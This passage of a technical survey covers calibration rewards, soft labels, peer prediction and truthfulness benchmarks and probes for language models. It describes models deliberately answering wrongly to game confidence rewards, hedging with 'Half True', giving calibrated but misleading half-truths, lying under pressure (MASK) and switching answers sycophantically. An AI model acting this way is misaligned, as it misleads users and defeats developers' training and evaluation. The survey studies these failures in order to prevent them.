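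They describe the reward as a betting game, in which a higher confidence is a larger bet. Under the log score, raising a stated confidence from 60% to 90% gains 0.41 if the answer is right and loses 1.39 if it is wrong. The raise therefore pays only if the chance of being right is above 77%. (The researchers cap the score near 0% and 100%, because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative.)

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, and its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. These gains carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, it stayed at about 0.29, although the model's stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

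Keeping the two tasks apart protects accuracy but can't improve it, so a developer would need to train the answers first. Damani and colleagues tried a version of this on HotpotQA. They took a model trained only for correctness and used the Brier score to train just its analysis and confidence. The resulting model had a calibration error of 0.08, against 0.03 for RLCR, and almost the same accuracy. The difference is small, and a developer who already has an accurate model may well prefer the separate method.

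### Confidence reward hacking

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines *confidence reward hacking* as answering wrongly on purpose so that a low stated confidence will be well calibrated. The paper proves a general condition for preventing it. If a reward function already makes honest confidence optimal, developers can check this condition by comparing the rewards for a right answer and a wrong answer, both stated at 0% confidence. If the reward for the right answer is lower, some honest attempts will receive a lower reward than deliberate mistakes.

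RLCR just passes, because a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 when stated at 0%. It would fail if the developer doubled the weight of the Brier score to improve calibration, because the right answer would then earn −1 and the wrong one would still earn 0. A model that honestly stated its probability *p* of being right would earn 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and 50%.

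Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under several different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, which are harder when a missing paragraph was relevant, and on mathematics problems from the middle difficulty level of DeepMath-103K. If the model's chance of being right is below the value in the second column, a deliberate mistake earns more reward on average than an honest attempt.

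| Reward | Mistakes pay below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness with a double Brier score | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with the log score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with about a fifth of the log score | 1% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |

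The theory predicts these results well. With the double Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, where its chance of being right was more often below 50%. Some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed completely under both hackable rewards.

Partial hacking is harder to notice because a model's overall accuracy can still rise during training if it gives up only on hard questions while improving on easy ones. Damani and colleagues saw no hacking when they trained with the log score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%. But they measured accuracy on questions that came with all the relevant paragraphs, so they might have missed a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing. Developers should therefore track accuracy separately for each level of difficulty.

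A reward can pass the test and still reduce accuracy. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which might suit medical questions. In theory none of these rewards can be hacked, and most kept accuracy close to what rewarding correctness alone achieved. But one that mixes features of the Brier and log scores reached only 22.6% accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems, compared with 39.4% for rewarding correctness alone.

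Their paper also connects stated confidence with rewards for abstaining. Suppose that, for a threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer earns −*t* and an abstention earns 0. A model stating confidence *q* answers whenever *t* is below *q*. Adding up these rewards over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the total gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, and a user can later choose to see only answers with a stated confidence above, say, 75%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the threshold in the question, using a single model for different thresholds. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model abstained on about 49% of questions instead of 19%. Its remaining answers were right about 81% of the time, short of the 90% target.

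### A probability for each of several answers

A confidence in one answer doesn't show what else might be true. If a doctor asks about a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, the answer "tuberculosis, 40%" leaves out the conditions that make up the other 60%. Models trained to give one answer also tend to repeat it when asked again, so repeated sampling is a poor way to find the alternatives.

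*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of right answers on the list minus the list's average Brier score, so the model does best by listing its most likely answers with honest confidences.

They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at once and compared it with a single-answer RLCR model that they asked three times. They used a medical dataset whose cases can have several acceptable diagnoses, incomplete HotpotQA questions with one right answer each, and short programming tasks. Each cell lists the single-answer model's figure first, then the three-answer model's.

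| Dataset | Right answers per set of three | Accuracy of the top answer | Calibration error of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| Incomplete HotpotQA | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 |

The lists contained more right answers on all three datasets. On the medical cases, the model also produced the lists with less than half as much text, because it didn't have to repeat its reasoning. But the drop from 55% to 43% for the top diagnosis is a serious drawback if a user reads only the first line. A doctor who wants to know what to test for would probably prefer the list.

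The model was poorly calibrated on HotpotQA because it strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, and training did not change this. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so the confidences should usually have added up to much less. An explicit "none of these" entry might help, since the model could assign the remaining probability to it.

### Calibrated and misleading

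All these methods need someone to mark each answer right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues gave each answer a graded score for how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer, but they counted any score above 0.5 as right before calculating the reward. A stated confidence of 60% therefore means a 60% chance that the grader will mark the answer right, not that the answer is 60% true.

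The best confidence to state for a near miss depends on how strict the grader is. The House office allowance rose 21% in 2022. A model that answers "20%" might assign a high probability to being within a point or two, but whether it should state a confidence of 95% or 5% depends on whether the grader accepts that margin. Labeling errors also change the best confidence to state. If 7.6% of true answers are labeled false and 7.6% of false answers are labeled true, as in the example of Ana and Ben, the best confidence for an answer that is certainly true is about 92%.

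If the labels for the minimum-wage claim came from the economists who took a side in the 2013 poll, the model would get the most reward by stating 52% confidence that the claim is true. That number would describe how the economists split, but a user could easily take it for the chance that minimum wages reduce employment.

Half-truths are the most serious problem, because a model can be rightly confident in them. Suppose a user asks whether Biden's policies are driving families into debt, and the model replies only with Jim Justice's accurate figure for credit card debt. A grader who checks the figure will mark the reply correct. If the model states 99% confidence and such figures are correct 99% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated and its expected reward is 0.98, even though the reply misleads the user.

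A fairer reply would add the missing context, but each addition could introduce an error. If that reply had an 85% chance of being error-free, its expected reward would be 0.72, so training would favour the misleading one.

Fixing this requires changing the verdict but not the formula. If raters marked a reply right only when it was accurate and left no false impression, the bare figure might pass 20% of the time and earn 0.04 on average. The fuller reply would still earn much more, even if it also passed less often than before. The stated confidence would then reflect doubt about both the facts and how raters will judge the framing. To separate the two, a developer could ask the model for two probabilities and score each against its own label.

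## Training on graded verdicts and on the spread of judgments

The rewards for stated confidence all require a verdict of right or wrong. If raters used five levels or disagreed, the developer must first decide what the model should predict. The easiest choice is to turn each verdict into a number. For example, *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) numbers PolitiFact's six ratings from 0 to 5.

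### Why one number is not enough

Suppose verdicts are scored on a five-level scale from 0 for False to 1 for True, in steps of 0.25, with Half True at 0.5. The model gives each claim a number, and training penalizes the squared difference between that number and a rater's verdict. The model minimizes its average penalty by giving the average of the possible verdicts, weighted by how likely each one is. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average penalty for an answer of *x* is 0.5*x*² + 0.5(1 − *x*)², which is lowest at *x* = 0.5.

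| Claim | Verdict the model expects | Best single number |
|---|---|---|
| A slanted statistic that every rater calls half true | 0.5 every time | 0.5 |
| The minimum-wage claim, rated by an evenly split panel | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 |
| A plain fact, such as an obscure date, that the model doesn't know | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 |

These claims need three different replies: the missing context, an account of the dispute, and "I don't know". Penalizing the absolute difference instead of the squared difference doesn't help. When judgments split evenly between 0 and 1, every number in that range gets the same average penalty, so training gives the model no guidance.

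A single number can still be useful for sorting claims. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, GPT-5.4 scored PolitiFact claims from 0 to 1 for how misleading they were. The average was 0.37 for True claims, 0.55 for Mostly True, 0.77 for Mostly False and 0.90 for False. Such scores may be enough to decide which posts a fact-checker should read first, but they aren't enough to write a reply, because a score of 0.55 doesn't show whether anything is wrong with the claim or what it is.

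### Scoring a forecast over ordered levels

A better target is a probability for each level. The model might give a claim a 60% chance of being rated Mostly True and a 40% chance of being rated Half True. A developer then needs a scoring rule that treats Half True as a smaller mistake than False when the verdict is Mostly True.

The ranked probability score, which Epstein introduced in 1969, does this. At each cutoff between levels, it takes the forecast probability that the verdict falls below the cutoff, subtracts 1 if it did or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. With five levels there are four cutoffs. The table shows two forecasts for a claim whose verdict is Mostly True.

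| | False | At or below Mostly False | At or below Half True | At or below Mostly True | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| 0.6 on Mostly True, 0.4 on Half True | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 on Mostly True, 0.4 on False | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.48 |

The forecast that puts 0.4 on False is off by 0.4 at three cutoffs instead of one, so its score is three times as high. Some versions of the score divide by the number of cutoffs, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) does, which changes these scores to 0.04 and 0.12.

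The log score depends only on the probability given to the true outcome, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains, so it rates the two forecasts equally, at ln 0.6, or about −0.51. The usual extension of the Brier score to five levels also ties them, at 0.32 each. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) therefore recommends the ranked probability score over both for ordered grades, such as those doctors give to medical images.

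The score is also proper, so a model can't improve its expected score by reporting probabilities that differ from its own estimates. Each cutoff is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the verdict Half True or lower?", and the model's answer receives an ordinary Brier score. Reporting its own estimates gives the model the best expected score on each question, and therefore on the total. With only two levels there is one cutoff, and the ranked probability score is the Brier score, as *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) notes.

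This separates the slanted statistic from the minimum-wage claim. If every rater calls a claim Half True, a forecast of 100% on Half True scores a perfect 0. If raters are split evenly between False and True, that forecast scores 2, while a forecast of 50% on False and 50% on True scores 1.

Oddly, the score, where lower is better, is better for symmetrical forecasts. Suppose the verdict is Half True and a forecast gives it a probability of 0.5. If the other 0.5 is split evenly between Mostly False and Mostly True, the score is 0.125. If it is all on Mostly True, the score is 0.25, although the misplaced probability is no further from the verdict. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* proposes a variant that removes this difference by adding up the absolute gaps and squaring the total.

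The variant would be a bad choice for training on verdicts, though, because it is not proper. If a model thinks Mostly False, Half True and Mostly True are equally likely, an honest forecast scores 0.81 on average (without dividing by the number of cutoffs), which is worse than the 0.67 for putting everything on Half True. For a panel split evenly between False and True, the variant gives the honest forecast and "certainly Half True" the same score, so it has the same problem as the single number.

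### Soft labels

When several raters judge each claim, developers can train on the spread of verdicts, which researchers call a soft label. If six of ten raters choose Mostly True and four choose Half True, the target is 60% Mostly True and 40% Half True, whereas a hard label would record only Mostly True.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of label on three datasets. In ChaosNLI, about 100 people per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In POPQUORN, about seven people rated the politeness of each text on a five-level scale. The third dataset contains photographs that are hard to recognise, with about 50 judgments each. The researchers trained only a small classifier on top of unchanged language and image models, and repeated each test ten times.

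They measured the gap between the model's forecast and the raters' spread with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. If raters split 60–40, the divergence is 0.31 for a forecast of 90–10 and 0.02 for a forecast of 70–30.

| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, hard labels | Divergence, soft labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
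| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| Hard photographs | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

Accuracy, meaning agreement with the majority vote, improved significantly on ChaosNLI and stayed about the same on the other two datasets. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but their results show a reduction that large only for the photographs. The average over the three datasets is about 20%, which is still worthwhile because the change takes no extra work once the votes exist.

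They also checked whether the models were more unsure about items on which people disagreed more. On ChaosNLI, the correlation more than doubled with soft labels, from 0.13 to 0.28, but at that level the models' uncertainty is still a weak guide to which items are disputed.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found that soft labels can make forecasts worse on comments that raters agree about, which such averages can conceal. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. They trained two Arabic language models on each dialect and on all three together, giving eight comparisons of hard and soft labels. Soft labels made little difference to how often the models matched the majority. They moved the forecasts closer to the raters' split on disputed comments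 in seven of the eight comparisons, but further from the raters' judgments on unanimous comments in six. The most likely explanation is that the models had become less sure about everything. In one case, a model's forecasts implied that 56% of the comments were disputed, when 25% were.

The number of raters may explain part of the difference between the two studies. If 90% of native speakers would call a comment sexist, three raters will still disagree about it 27% of the time. If opinion is split evenly, three raters will be unanimous 25% of the time. Three judgments therefore give a noisy estimate of how divided people are, while 50 or 100 give a fairly good one.

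Researchers have mostly tested soft labels on tasks other than fact-checking, perhaps because the method needs several verdicts on each claim and fact-checkers usually publish only one. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) comes closer to fact-checking, since it concerns political arguments that leave a step unstated, as many half-truths do. A model trained on soft labels found 71% of these implicit arguments, compared with 61% for one trained on majority labels. Raters disagreed most about these arguments, and a majority vote often recorded them as no argument. However, the two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

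Sahitaj and colleagues tested a model trained on PolitiFact's published verdicts, which give each claim a single rating. When the model had to choose among five ratings from the claim's wording alone, it was right 30% of the time, about as often as if it had always answered "False" on their data. Adding the setting and the speaker's name raised its accuracy to 35%, not far below the 39% it reached with evidence. Soft labels would not stop a model from relying on cues such as the setting or the speaker's name.

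Soft labels may also help less with routine fact-checking data. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 1,749 items used to test automated fact-checkers and found 9.1% of them ambiguous and another 6.7% mislabelled. If only one claim in eleven is ambiguous, a method that improves forecasts on disputed claims but worsens them on clear ones could easily do more harm than good. The mislabelled items need correcting, because a soft label would only record the mistake as a difference of opinion. It makes sense to collect many verdicts on claims on which the first two or three raters disagree, and to report results separately for clear and disputed claims.

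### Asking two questions

Even a full forecast can leave unclear whether experts disagree or the model lacks the answer. A 50% chance of True and a 50% chance of False is the best forecast both for a claim on which experts are evenly split and for a settled claim that the model can't classify as true or false. The model should tell the user about a dispute only in the first case.

A developer can separate them by asking the model two questions about each claim: how likely is each verdict to be correct, and how likely are two qualified judges to disagree if they rate the claim independently?

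| Claim | How likely is each verdict? | How likely are two judges to disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| A slanted statistic that everyone calls half true | Half True 100% | 0% |
| A claim on which experts are evenly split | False 50%, True 50% | 50% |
| A settled fact that the model doesn't know | False 50%, True 50% | Near 0% |

A developer needs only two independent verdicts on a claim to score the model's answer to the question about disagreement. The developer records 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match, then applies the Brier score to the answer. Two verdicts give little information about any one claim, but over many claims this scoring rewards the model for stating the true chance of disagreement.

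The question about the correct verdict is harder to score on contested claims because they have no agreed answer. One option is to score it only on settled claims and rely on the model's calibration carrying over to contested ones, although calibration often carries over poorly to new subjects. But the alternative, scoring the model against a randomly chosen expert, would turn the answer back into a forecast of how experts are split.

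Models seem to predict disagreement poorly unless they are trained to do it. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three annotators would call each comment sexist. They measured how often a disputed comment got a more divided forecast than a unanimous one, where 50% is chance. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 54% to 62%, depending on the dialect, and a simple program that only weighs which words appear scored 59% to 60%. The models trained on soft labels did slightly better, at 60% to 66%. Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that a language model's own uncertainty is not a substitute for a measure of human disagreement.

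Predicting whether economists disagree about the minimum wage may be easier than predicting how three strangers will judge a comment, because economists have written at length about their dispute. This hypothesis needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

For some claims, an explanation would be more useful than either number. Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025) argue in *Dis2Dis* that when people disagree about a verdict because a claim is ambiguous, a system should explain the ambiguity instead of predicting the verdict. They propose rewriting the claim to spell out a reading that the evidence clearly supports. This would suit Ben Carson's statement about "anyone" involved in voter fraud, and a model could be trained to imitate the rewritten claims. Rewriting would help less when economists read the minimum-wage claim the same way but disagree about the evidence.

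### Rewarding answers without trusted labels

Training on graded verdicts and training on the spread of judgments both require judges whose verdicts the developer trusts. For very hard questions, such judges may not exist, especially if the model knows more than its raters. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction, a method from economics that rewards an answer for helping to predict other participants' answers.

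Several models answer the same question. A further model, which can be small and ignorant, estimates the probability that one participant will give the answer it gave. It then reads another participant's answer and estimates the probability again. The participant whose answer it read earns

ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

An answer that raises the estimate from 20% to 50% earns 0.92, and a misleading answer that lowers it from 20% to 10% earns −0.69. The idea is that a participant who understands a problem can help predict both the right answer and the mistakes others will make, while a false or empty answer helps less.

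Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other stable pattern of behaviour rewards any participant more than everyone being honest. If the models' starting beliefs differ, an approximate version of the result holds for large and varied groups.

For the training experiment, they first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four Llama models, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and discarded the correct answers. A model with only 135 million parameters made the predictions. Training the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of its lost accuracy, and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model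 judge the answers directly.

The result is impressive for such a weak supervisor. It shows that the method can undo trained deception, but it doesn't show that the method can teach a model new facts. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model.

The method also depends on how many participants are honest. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. Small predictors often worked better than large ones. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues therefore advise testing several predictors on questions with known answers, so a developer still needs some trusted labels.

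Its results are weakest on the subjects where labels are most contested. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' starting beliefs differ more outside the sciences, a condition their main proof rules out.

A more basic problem is that peer prediction rewards honesty rather than truth. If every participant has picked up the same myth from its training data, sincerely repeating the myth predicts the others' answers well. In theory, the method discourages half-truths, because leaving out useful information lowers the score. But the training experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the method discourages accurate but misleading statements.

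### When the middle verdict becomes a default

Graded verdicts also give a model a new way to hedge. Suppose a model must choose one of five grades for a claim and assigns all five equal probability. The table shows what each choice earns on average if the grades are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

| Reward | Choosing Half True | Choosing False or True |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
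| 1 minus the distance from the verdict | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 minus the squared distance | 0.88 | 0.63 |

When the reward gives partial credit for near misses, Half True is the safest guess for a model that cannot tell how accurate a claim is. An exact-match reward removes this advantage, but it trains such a model to guess the most common grade instead, which is False in Sahitaj and colleagues' PolitiFact data.

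Under the ranked probability score, where lower is better, choosing the middle grade is no longer the best option for an uncertain model. A model that assigns equal probability to all five grades scores 0.8 on average if it reports those probabilities and 1.2 if it puts everything on Half True. The developer also has to show users the full forecast, because an app that displays only the average grade would still read "half true".

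A model that writes its own answers needs a different reward, because it could score perfectly by writing something false and forecasting "False". Rewarding correctness as well solved this problem for stated confidence, and it works here too. The reward can be the answer's grade, from 0 to 1, minus a quarter of the ranked probability score. A deliberately false answer then gets at most 0, and an honest model averages at least 0, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes on purpose.

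However, this reward makes safe half-truths more attractive. An answer that is certain to be graded Half True scores 0.5. A straight answer that has a chance *p* of being graded True, and is otherwise graded False, scores *p*² on average, so it does better only if *p* is above 71%. Without the forecast, the threshold is 50%. Lowering the value of Half True would reduce this incentive, but the developer would then have to check again that deliberate mistakes don't increase the reward.

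Models already show some of this tendency when they act as raters. According to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), several studies have found that language models avoid extreme scores when they evaluate text. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites work by Licht and colleagues in which models bunched their scores around a few preferred values. But not all models give ratings near the middle. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), models predicted how people would rate videos. Qwen's ratings clustered near the midpoint, while Gemini's were too low, averaging 2.66 against 3.51 for people. Giving the models examples or having them reason step by step reduced the clustering but did not remove it.

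These raters were judging videos and texts, not the truth of claims, so developers should test their own model for the habit. The simplest test uses plain facts that all raters have marked True or False, which a good model should almost never rate half true. If it does so more often for obscure facts than for famous ones, it is probably using the middle grade to mean "I don't know".

Developers can also offer "I don't know" as a separate option. Half True verdicts that disappear when the option is available were probably expressions of doubt, and those that remain are more likely to be judgments about the claim. Another test is to ask about a fact and its denial in separate conversations. A model that rates both "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge did not open in 1931" Half True is avoiding the question.

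The overall share of middle verdicts is a poor check by itself, because a model could match the raters' 20% and still give Half True verdicts to the wrong claims. It is better to require the model to explain what is accurate and what is missing or wrong in each claim it gives a middle verdict, and to have raters check a sample. For the credit card claim, a model should be able to name the debt figures that the post left out. An explanation such as "The reality is more complicated" is too vague, because it could follow any claim.

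## Testing whether the training worked

Checking middle verdicts is useful for a model that rates claims. But a chatbot mostly writes answers, so its developer needs to know whether training made those answers more truthful. Each of the main tests can detect only the faults that its labels distinguish.

### TruthfulQA

For several years TruthfulQA was probably the best-known test of truthfulness. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released it in 2021, with 817 questions that invite *imitative falsehoods*, errors that models pick up from their training text. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In the early results, larger models did worse than smaller ones because they had learned popular misconceptions better.

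TruthfulQA has several correct and incorrect reference answers for each question. Many are paraphrases of one another, to help a grader recognise the same answer in different words. Human raters judged free-form answers using 13 labels, including some for partly true answers, but the main scores counted each answer only as truthful or not. "I have no comment" counted as truthful, so the paper also reports how many answers were informative.

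The paraphrases made it easier to guess the answer in the multiple-choice version, which combined one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. Many testers showed models all the options at once. If three options meant the same thing, none could be the single correct answer, so a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The researcher Alex Turner showed that simple rules could score nearly 80% without using the question.

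The creators responded with a version that gives each question one correct and one incorrect option, similar in format and length where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the creators took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is fairly weak evidence, because a random guess is right 50% of the time with two options and at most 20% of the time with five or six.

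Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably already close to human performance on the two-option version, so the test isn't very informative about current models. Choosing between two answers also doesn't show whether a model would have declined to answer, misled the user by leaving something out, or described a dispute fairly.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single right answer. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Google researchers found wrong labels, near-duplicates and an uneven mix of topics in the set. In 2025 they released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions.

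The "not attempted" label makes caution visible, but testers still have to turn three counts into a ranking. Both tests use an F-score, which simplifies to

F = 2 × correct answers / (attempted questions + all questions)

Answering one more question raises the F-score on average if the chance of being right is above *F*/2, where *F* is the current score. Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA give an F-score of 0.23, so the model would gain by answering any question on which it had more than a 12% chance of being right. Even with an F-score of 0.9, a model would gain by answering at 46% confidence. Unlike plain accuracy, the F-score discourages wild guesses, but the threshold for answering never rises above 50%.

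### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, goes further by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so scores run from −100 to 100. Its 6,000 questions cover law, health, business, software and other professional subjects. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones, so the benchmark leaves out contested claims by design.

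In the original results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but came first with a score of 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-5's score works out to about −10. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36.

Current models do much better, and their ranking still depends on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. It ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46. The table includes the remaining figures, calculated from the published ones, and scores under the penalty of 4 points per error that *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses to test systems that look up documents.

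| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly right or declined | 10% | 37% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 68 | 59 |
| Score if errors cost 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score if errors cost 4 | −20 | 40 |

The two models tie when the scoring deducts about half a point for each error. Someone who can easily check each answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who will act on the answers without checking them should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

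Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's wrong answers among all its responses that weren't fully correct (wrong answers, partly correct answers and refusals). This rate can mislead on its own. Its *AA-Omniscience* page gives the lowest rate on the benchmark's previous version, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

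The company's overall ranking of models has a milder form of the same problem. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark contributes up to 10 points and a low hallucination rate up to 5. A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 points, while a model that answered every question and got 40% right would get 4.

AA-Omniscience also has a middle grade. If the right answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is "partially correct". It earns 0, the same as "I don't know", although most people would find it more useful. But the grade covers only accurate answers at the wrong level of detail, so a developer could give it some credit without also rewarding misleading answers.

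Test instructions matter too. AA-Omniscience testers tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer (*Beyond Confidence*, 2026, reproduces the instructions). The testers in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* asked questions without instructions and applied the penalty afterwards, to measure how cautious each product is by default. Users rarely add such a warning, so a developer should test with and without it. If a model is cautious only when warned, training has taught it to follow an instruction about guessing, and it will still guess when users don't give that instruction.

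### MASK

None of these tests can distinguish a mistake from a lie. MASK, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, is designed to. Testers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes. They then pressure it to say something else, for instance by having it play a spokesperson for a company with something to hide. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

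Suppose a model wrongly believes that members of Congress raised their own pay in 2022. If it says so to a user, a factual test marks it wrong and MASK marks it honest. If it denies the raise under pressure, the factual test marks it right and MASK marks it dishonest. In the original MASK study, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which is a good reason to report accuracy and honesty separately.

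MASK still uses a binary comparison, between a statement and a belief. Paltering therefore passes, because every sentence matches what the model believes.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Developers can also test whether a model's internal activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a statement's label from its activations. Most probes use binary labels. One study from 2026 found that these labels miss a signal that models have, while another found that they can be enough if the training examples are varied.

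In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added a third label to "true" and "false": "neither", for statements that a model has no basis for judging. They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" statements, they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

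Binary probes often labeled such statements true or false with high confidence, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had added a way for them to return "neither" when their confidence was low. A probe trained on all three labels did much better and generalized better to new subjects. Asking the models directly was also unreliable because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, labeled too many statements false.

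Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured the effective number of directions needed to describe truth and falsehood in the models' activations as 1.93 out of a possible 2. One direction would be enough if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of a single line, so the models seem to represent "false" as more than the absence of "true" and to have a separate signal for unfamiliar statements.

This implies that labelling unfamiliar claims "false" in binary training could teach a model to confuse ignorance with falsehood. A separate "I don't know" label avoids that. The study gives no support for a "half true" grade, though, because its "neither" statements were about invented things. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as another case that binary probes can't represent, but they didn't test any.

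In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) kept binary true/false labels but varied the type of statement. The five types were definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethics, where "true" meant generally recognised as right. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

These probes barely beat chance at detecting sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. To elicit it, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a user had claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But some of these switches may have been sincere changes of mind, which a truth probe should not flag, since a model could reasonably give weight to someone with a doctorate in the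 subject.

A probe trained on all the data did well on every subject, including sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that models' truth directions range from those shared across all these subjects to those specific to one. Training a model to be an assistant appears to rearrange these directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after it.

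Binary labels were therefore enough to find a general truth direction when the examples were varied enough. By analogy, a developer who trains only on trivia may get a model that is truthful about trivia but still gives in to a confident user. Grading the labels more finely would not help with that, but adding questions asked under social pressure might. The analogy is imperfect because reading a direction is different from controlling behaviour. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along the general direction, the model's answers got slightly worse, while pushing along subject-specific directions increased the model's confidence in right answers.

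### Audits of deployed chatbots

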